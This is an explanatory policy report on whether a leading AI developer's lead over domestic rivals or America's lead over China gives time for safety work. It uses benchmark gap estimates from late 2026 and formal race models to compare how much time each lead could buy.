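# National lead or company lead: which margin gives time for AI safety?

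## What are a company lead and a national lead, and how could either buy time for safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and their closest foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese. They all want more capable models, but they also have to make them safe, which is separate work. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, align it (train it to do what its developers intend), and protect its files from theft. This work takes people, months and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) that a company could instead use to build a stronger model.

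A developer that stops for safety work while its rivals carry on loses ground. Some writers on AI policy conclude that a developer with a lead can stop for a while to test, align and secure its models, and still be in first place when it starts again. If they are right, policies that lengthen a lead are partly safety policies. But a developer's lead over a domestic rival is a different margin from its lead over every developer in China.

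The company lead is how far ahead in time the leading developer is of its nearest rival in the same country. The national lead is how far ahead the best American model is of the best Chinese one. If the best Chinese model today can do what the best American model could do eight months ago, the national lead is eight months. This figure measures past progress, but a developer that wants to pause needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's current level. That will also be eight months only if the rival progresses as fast as the leader did. The rival may take less time if it can copy the leader, or more if it is short of chips.

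Spending a lead means slowing or stopping capability work while rivals catch up, to gain safety time. Safety time is delay in capability progress that somebody uses to make AI systems safer. A company whose new data centre opens three months late loses three months of lead, but gains safety time only if its researchers use those months for safety work they would otherwise have skipped.

### The smallest gap sets the limit

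If a developer slows down alone, the most time it can gain is its lead over the closest rival that does not slow down. Its larger leads over other rivals add no time, because the closest one will catch up first.

Suppose company A is 2 months ahead of company B, which is also American, and 6 months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If A alone stops development, it has 2 months to work on safety before B catches up. It can't use the other 4 months of its lead over China without falling behind B. If A and B both stop, A has 6 months before the Chinese developer catches up.

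If A is 4 months ahead of the Chinese developer and 7 months ahead of B, it can slow down on its own for 4 months before the Chinese developer catches up. Requiring B to slow down too adds no time, because the Chinese developer would still catch up after 4 months. Only a Chinese slowdown would give A more time, up to 7 months if B doesn't slow down.

If the company lead is c months and the national lead is n months, a leader that acts alone can spend the smaller of c and n on safety. Under a common rule, a speed limit that binds every developer in a country, it can spend n. The rule gives the leader n − c more months when the national lead is longer, and no extra time otherwise. Consolidation, the merging of several developers into fewer projects or into one, could have the same effect by removing B as an independent competitor.

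The rule has to cover every American developer that is ahead of China. If the example with the 6-month national lead included a third American company 3 months behind A, a pact between only A and B would increase A's time for safety from 2 months to 3.

Also, only A has the full 6 months. B is just 4 months ahead of China, so if both companies freeze where they stand, the Chinese developer passes B after 4 months while A is still in front. If they could instead advance up to A's present level, B would catch up with A in 2 months and both could wait for the remaining 4, but A would give up its company lead. *Slowing AI*, a forum post on when extra time is most valuable, describes the same effect with a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations, which holds back the leaders and lets the others catch up. A higher price for compute, by contrast, would slow everyone about equally.

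All these figures are upper limits, because a leader that uses its whole lead for safety ends up level with its rival. A careful leader that wants to stay ahead would keep some months in reserve. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that with a two-year lead over China, perhaps six months could go to safety. The other eighteen months would be the reserve.

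Whether the ceiling is high enough depends on how long the safety work takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a method of controlling an advanced AI system that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose first place to a less careful one. On the numbers above, B is 2 months behind, so A cannot do the work alone without being overtaken. If B is bound and China is 6 months behind, A can finish the work just as China catches up. If China is 4 months behind, no arrangement among American companies gives A enough time.

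A leader can also accept worse performance for the sake of safety. Bostrom's example is a safe AI system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slow system until its researchers found a faster one that was also safe.

### Slowing costs as much lead as stopping

Pacing means deliberately running capability research below its maximum speed without stopping it. Gaining a given amount of safety time this way uses up exactly as much of the lead as stopping would.

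Let the leader be g months ahead, and let it move at a fraction f of its rival's speed. Measure capability in months of the rival's progress, with the rival at zero today. After t months the rival stands at t and the leader at g + ft. They are level when t = g + ft, so parity comes after

t = g / (1 − f) months.

If the leader had kept to its rival's speed, it would have reached every level of capability g months before the rival did. When the rival catches up, both reach the same level at the same time, so the leader reaches that level g months later than it otherwise would have, whatever the value of f.

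Each month that the leader works at a fraction f of full speed uses up 1 − f months of its lead. With a lead of g = 6 months and f = 0.5, parity comes after 12 months. The leader makes 6 months' worth of progress in that time, so it has gained 6 months of delay. Parity comes after 6 months if the leader stops completely (f = 0) and after five years if it works at nine-tenths speed (f = 0.9), but the total delay is 6 months in both cases.

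A full stop, though, gives researchers one fixed model to study for half a year, while half speed gives them a whole year in which stronger models keep arriving. Nobody can finish Bostrom's control method until the rest of the system exists, which is a reason to save the lead for one long stop near the end. *Slowing AI* also leans towards saving the lead. Any lead a company uses now is unavailable later, and later time is probably worth more, because safety researchers will then have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. The post concedes that much of this depends on people realising that they are near the end. A company that saves its lead could miss the right moment, or find that the lead has shrunk in the meantime.

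The formula also assumes that the leader's full speed equals its rival's. Suppose the leader could move twice as fast as the rival. It could then halve its speed indefinitely and keep its present lead, though the lead would stop growing. If it slowed further, to half the rival's speed, a 6-month lead would give 9 months of delay instead of 6 by the time the rival caught up. This difference in speed could matter a good deal if leading developers begin to pull away through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. If the lead is already shrinking with the leader at full speed, slowing slightly gives a delay of less than g.

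### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a lead leaves room for caution is older than the present competition with China. Bostrom (2014) touched on it in *Superintelligence* while discussing races between AI projects, writing that it is good for a leader to know it is ahead because it then knows it has "some margin for additional safety precautions". A project could be a company, an academic team or a state programme, but his evidence on the size of leads was all national. For six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, the second country was between 1 and 60 months behind the first.

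Bostrom also explained why a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability. In his example, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence, far beyond human ability. The first project therefore finishes three months before the second reaches the self-improvement point. If development goes like that, a month's delay near the end sets the leader back much further in capability than a month's delay at the start.

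A month may also allow far more safety work. In another of Bostrom's examples, a project is six months ahead in emulating human brains on computers. Running at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations could work on the control of AI for the equivalent of 50,000 years before a competitor's emulations appeared. The figure is fanciful, but the same reasoning applies to AI models that do safety research.

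A decade later, *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that democracies need a healthy national lead over China, partly so that they can "cash in" some of it for safety. They might delay by six months during an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress he expected once AI automates AI research, or move a large share of compute from capability work to alignment. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this, but a two-month lead would leave none and both sides would race through. The argument treats the democracies as a single competitor, which is correct under the smallest-gap rule only if something binds the American companies together. Otherwise, a two-year national lead gives only as much time for safety as the leading company has over its nearest rival.

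Amodei answered this in the ChinaTalk interview by arguing that Western companies can all come under the same law, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions, while the United States and China have no shared authority above them. He also preferred export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to speeding up AI development. Both keep America ahead, but speeding up uses the time that the lead was supposed to provide.

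In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* applied the argument to research into the inner workings of AI models. He thought well-enforced export controls could give America a lead of one or two years, and that using part of it to slow down might decide whether a reliable "MRI for AI" existed before very powerful systems did. Without the controls, he expected America and China to reach such systems at the same time, with no chance of slowing down. By his own dates, the lead might not be long enough. He would bet on such a tool within five to ten years, though Anthropic was aiming for a good part of it by 2027, and he thought the powerful systems could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, and the tool took five to ten years, even a two-year delay would be too short.

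In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei doubted that companies within democracies would slow down at all, given the money at stake. He compared slowing them to stopping a freight train with a toe, though he thought compelling evidence of danger might make it barely possible. A single law could bind all the companies, but without one, most of the national lead can't be used for safety whenever the company lead is shorter.

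In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives separate figures for national and company leads. In one plan, the US government secures one to three years of lead for safety work. In another, with less political will, a leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months.

A longer national lead could also help without anyone choosing to slow down, by easing the pressure to rush. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that tighter controls could secure a national lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argued that close Chinese competition would push companies to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and make governments reluctant to regulate. Whether a longer lead would ease that pressure depends on how companies and governments behave, so the size of the lead alone cannot settle it. By September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was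 calling for a deliberate, coordinated slowdown, which he hoped could give an extra year or two without America losing its lead.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern (2024) asks what the racers would do after winning. If America builds human-level AI a year or two before China, what happens in that time, and what happens when China catches up? The same question applies to a lead used for safety, because a leader that spends its whole lead on safety work ends up with a safer model and an equally capable rival that may have done none of that work. Sharing safety methods would help a little, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. Aschenbrenner proposed that once America is clearly going to win, it offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. But China has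 reason to accept only while America is visibly ahead, so each month America spends on safety before making the offer weakens it.

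## How far ahead are American developers of China, and of one another?

At the start of December 2026, the best publicly available American model is about three months ahead of the best Chinese one on a broad index of ability, and about six to eight months ahead on some harder tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within weeks of one another. Most of these estimates compare when two models first reached the same score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

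### The national lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure. It compares closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and whose "Progress Index" puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September.

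The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. It has since grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model has come out. Moonshot's customers could use the model even earlier. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it through the company's paid service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. The 52-day figure is more useful to a developer considering a pause, because it is how long Moonshot would have taken to match Anthropic on this index if Anthropic had stopped at Fable 5.1.

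The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025, and a gap of about seven months on a narrower test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

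The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the index limited to cyber tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and that the best closed models had reached 171 by October. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

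Government testers get similar or larger figures. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a combined measure of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In July, the two institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models.

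In May, Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months". That is consistent with nearly all of these figures but too vague for planning a pause.

### The company lead

The company lead can be calculated the same way, from release dates and index scores. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart give both models 166 points on the ECI. Artificial Analysis also scored them equally, at 53 points each on its Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index. Google therefore took 42 days to match Anthropic, or 29 counting to 30 September, when selected partners got Argon.

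Even 42 days is an upper limit, because Google may not have been the nearest rival. By 23 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 on this index, so the company lead that day was zero.

Epoch AI also keeps a dated list of models that set a new ECI record, which includes some earlier cases to compare with this one.

| Model that set the level | Released | First rival model to match or beat it | Released | Days |
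|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), at the latest | 13 October 2026 | 42 |

The differences in score are small. Epoch AI's error range is 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The ranges overlap, so it isn't certain that OpenAI's model was better.

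A developer with a short lead can also stay in first place for a long time by releasing new models. OpenAI held the record for about seven months, from April to November 2025, with four successive models, but its rivals needed only 103 days to pass GPT-5.

The order among the companies has also changed. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, which put it ahead of the others. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, but it had been slightly higher before the doubling, so Anthropic caught up and is now progressing faster than OpenAI. If that difference lasts, the company lead will grow. The data are sparse, though, and OpenAI has since made large gains.

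### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the gap based on a single model can differ by months. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had upset the usual estimate of six to twelve months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Raschka later calculated a lag of 95 days on the day Moonshot released the weights. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the lag was at least four months and guessed six.

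The shortest of these figures come from comparing Kimi K3's release date with those of the few American models that still ranked above it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol only 7 days before Kimi K3, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 37 days before. But a developer is a week behind only if it has matched a week-old model, and Kimi K3 still ranked below both of these.

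The choice of benchmark made an even bigger difference. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came first, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, in a contest where people rate web pages built by models. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39 per cent right, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90.

Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also found two of the largest gaps on tests that only CAISI can run, as a commenter noticed in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. The commenter thought DeepSeek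 had probably tuned its model to public tests, but added that a sceptic could say American officials find American models best on tests nobody else can check. The larger gap across the eight private benchmarks makes tuning the likelier explanation, which is a reason to trust the longer estimates somewhat more than the shorter ones.

Old tests also make the gap look smaller. Once two models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't tell them apart, and the later one appears to have caught up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on four benchmarks of their time, as a percentage of the best result. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7 and the open-weight Llama-2-70B got 39.9. By December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was at 95.5 and DeepSeek V3 at 94.1. The two may really have been that close, or the questions may no longer have been hard enough to show a difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities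 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the testing organisation METR, reports that the problem is getting worse.

Comparing open models with closed ones is only a proxy for comparing China with America. It works because the best open-weight models are Chinese; the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed. If one of those is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the national lead is shorter than the three months Raschka estimates.

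Counting unreleased American models would lengthen the American lead. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model as a further step beyond GPT-6.2. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, estimates from METR's chart of Anthropic's models that two unnamed ones differed from public models of the same date by about 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress. This is a guess, but it suggests that some unreleased models are ahead of public ones by a matter of weeks. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so only the difference in how long each side holds its models back affects the national lead.

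### What a month is worth

As Bostrom argued, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. The clearest evidence of a speed-up is in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers track progress in pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

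In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, a developer three months ahead of its rival had a loss 0.0055 lower. At the new rate, the difference is 0.039, which would have required a 21-month lead at the old rate.

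If a rival stays 0.0055 behind the leader while both speed up, its lag falls from three months to about 13 days. If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows, so Chinese developers must also speed up to stay the same number of months behind. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

But sevenfold is almost certainly too high for ability as a whole, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining. OpenAI's models improved a great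 deal in those years, so the slow early line understates their progress and makes the bend in 2026 look sharper than it was.

The bend may also be partly due to OpenAI's own history. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the speed-up is a one-time catch-up. Anthropic's data could help to settle this, since a catch-up at OpenAI should not affect another company's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a speed limit.

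Broader measures suggest that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is what nostalgebraist found for each company. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The Progress Index suggests a similar speed-up in late 2026. By Raschka's figures, the best score by a closed model was at least 323 on 9 June, at least 337 on 1 September and 368 on 3 December. If the first two figures are close to the true scores, the best score rose by about 14 points in twelve weeks and then by about 31 in thirteen. This is only a rough check, because points on such an index are not equal steps in ability.

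scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. A developer four months ahead would then have a model that can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long, but the leader would still have only four months for safety work.

### The lead in compute

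America is much further ahead in chips than in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes a lead of a few months in research and a multiyear lead in compute, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The gap in new chips is wider. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, at 4 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

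America's lead over China in models is much smaller than its ninefold lead in compute, partly because no single American company has all of that compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. Chinese developers also narrow the gap by copying from American models. The compute lead could still matter a great deal if America slowed down and later needed to speed up again, but it doesn't measure how many months a developer has to spare.

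### Which gap is smaller?

On most of the evidence, the leading American developer's lead over its domestic rivals is smaller than the American lead over China. The company lead was at most six weeks for Fable 5.1 and about zero in late October, while the national lead was three to eight months. A rule that applied to all American developers could therefore give the leading one more time for safety work.

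The time that a national lead adds to a company lead depends on the measure. Google matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 after 42 days, and the Chinese developer Moonshot matched it after 52, going by release dates and Artificial Analysis's scores. On those figures, a rule that held back every American developer would have given Anthropic ten extra days. If the national lead is instead eight months, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rule would have added more than six months.

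For a short while, a Chinese developer may have been closer to the American leader than any other American company was. On 23 October, Willison reported, Opus 5.5 had 58 points on the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53. Anthropic's nearest rival on that list was Chinese, and in that position a rule for American companies adds no time. By early December, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

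The private and cyber tests probably deserve more weight here than a broad index, because developers can't tune their models to unseen questions and because hacking skill is one of the dangers that safety work is meant to contain. On those tests, China is at least four months behind and usually more than six. By that measure, the gap between the company lead and the national lead offers a useful amount of time, but developers could use it only under a rule that binds Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. Amazon's Ergo could continue as before, since it is still behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

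## Does being ahead make a developer more careful?

A lead gives a developer the chance to slow down, but the developer may not take it. A company two months ahead could spend those months on safety, or it could keep going at full speed and try to get three months ahead. Several economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that bear on which a self-interested leader would choose. In most of the models, extra racers make the race more dangerous. The models differ more on how the leader behaves, largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether a developer that is already winning still gains from a bigger lead.

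### When only first place counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability c, its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

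A working system is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to the second team, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, and the highest safety level that meets this condition is

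s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4. If its lead doubles, so does its safety.

This is about the clearest support for the idea that a lead increases safety. It is also consistent with the smallest-gap rule, because Δ is the lead over the second team only.

The e in the formula is the enmity of the team behind. A rival that hates losing will cut more safety to win, so the leader can use less of its lead for safety. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a Chinese developer might well mind losing to an American company more than another American company would. If its enmity were 1 and the domestic rival's 0.5, the leader would need twice as large a lead over the Chinese developer as over the domestic rival to maintain the same level of safety. A month of national lead would then allow less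 safety than a month of company lead.

A given lead produces more safety when enmity is lower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so that losing hurts less. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms mind seeing the money go to those causes 40 per cent as much as they mind a disaster. The paper's formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625. If enmity started at 1, a lead of 0.3 now gives a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3.

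More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because they shrink the lead. If each team draws its capability at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five.

The teams are safer, on average, if none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Two teams with an enmity of 1 then have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, down from 67. This can be true even though Bostrom later remarks in *Superintelligence* that it is good for a leader to know it is ahead. In the two-team example, knowing its lead makes a leader more careful if the lead is above 0.5 and less careful if it is below, as most leads are. A developer that learns it is barely ahead cuts nearly all its safety, and in late 2026 the leading American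 companies are within weeks of one another.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that winning narrowly is worth as much as winning easily. The leader gets a payoff of 1 either way, so its only use for a spare lead is to improve safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several other ways real companies benefit from an early lead: more users supply more data to improve the model, better models speed up the company's own research, and customers who have built their work around one system find it costly to switch. A company that expects these gains has a reason to keep racing even when no competitor is close behind.

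### More racers, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of being the first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do a wide range of mental work at or above human level). Safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

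If more firms share the same total industry resources, a larger part goes to speed, because each firm has more rivals to beat and being first is worth a great deal. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it, so a firm that slows down to prevent one gives up some of its chance of winning for a benefit that its rivals share.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the risk is high enough to turn the expected value of reaching AGI from positive to negative. Firms race even above this size. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation for the same reason, since a rule that applies to every firm removes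 some of the pressure to keep up.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. More compute can also make the outcome safer if the number of competing firms is below a critical size, because the firms spend some of it on safety, but above that size it makes the outcome more dangerous. The large American lead in compute could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many companies are racing with it.

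Competition can also make firms wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. If their systems are likely to share the same faults and testing before release is unreliable, each firm would rather release second and learn from what happens to the first. The firm that is behind may then be more willing to wait. But the model is about release dates, and a company that holds back a finished system can keep training the next one.

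### Months and probabilities

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race in which a bigger lead always helps. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

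A capable model is dangerous for as long as it exists, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows what it will do. Knowledge from safety research lowers both dangers. A year of research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, which is why delay is useful. But delay also means more time exposed to the existing model, so the gain is smaller than that figure suggests.

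Gan adds up this danger over the period as cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is the fall in cumulative hazard if the developers take one month longer, so a V of 1 per cent means a fall of 0.01. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a business of some value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. An earlier finish improves a developer's odds of the prize without guaranteeing it. How fast a developer wants to go then depends on four numbers:

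- N, the number of developers, is 3.
- r, the monthly discount rate, is 0.25 per cent. This is how much a developer loses by getting its reward a month later.
- π, the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain, is 0.5.
- κ, the sensitivity of the contest, is 7.5 per cent a month. With this value, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Suppose N developers are tied and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. Its project accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month sooner would add V/N to the total.

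In return, the developer gets its reward a month earlier, which is worth r, and becomes more likely to win the prize. Its chance in an even race is 1/N, and a month's head start adds κ(N − 1)/N². With three developers, that adds 1.7 percentage points to a chance of 33.3 per cent. The improvement is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 per cent, of everything the developer expects to receive.

The developer stops speeding up when the extra danger matches the gain:

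V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent, so a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

If a common rule sets one research share for all developers, they finish together. One of them wins the prize whatever the speed, so going faster gains them nothing in the contest, and whoever sets the rule to maximise their joint profit has to count the whole hazard. The condition becomes V = r, or 0.25 per cent a month. The racing figure is 8.3 per cent, 33 times as high. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each developer counting only a third of the hazard, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

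| Case in Gan's model | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, of which one restrains itself | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
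| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule stops research almost completely. With a research share of 0.06 per cent, progress continues only because each developer's compute doubles every six months.

If only one developer adopts this share, risk falls by about 27 per cent as much as it does under the common rule. The other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, and finish about four years before it does. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita is more hopeful that rivals will slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, and by speeding up if it is small. The baseline is exactly on the boundary, where they do neither.

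Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. This figure assumes each remaining developer keeps the compute it had, so it applies to a company leaving the race, not to two companies merging and pooling their chips.

More safety research leads the developers to speed up. When Gan raises safety research's share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent, the three racers increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because speed has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 per cent. A leader that spends more on safety than its rivals may therefore also be going faster.

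### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, then chose the κ that would make them do so. The 8.3 per cent follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence of how strongly the prize motivates real companies.

Other inputs change the size of these results considerably. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, racing developers need only a 1.7 per cent fall in hazard to accept a month's delay, and a common rule cuts the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent. If the contest is half as sensitive to speed as in the baseline, three developers take 29.4 months and the risk is 49 per cent. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

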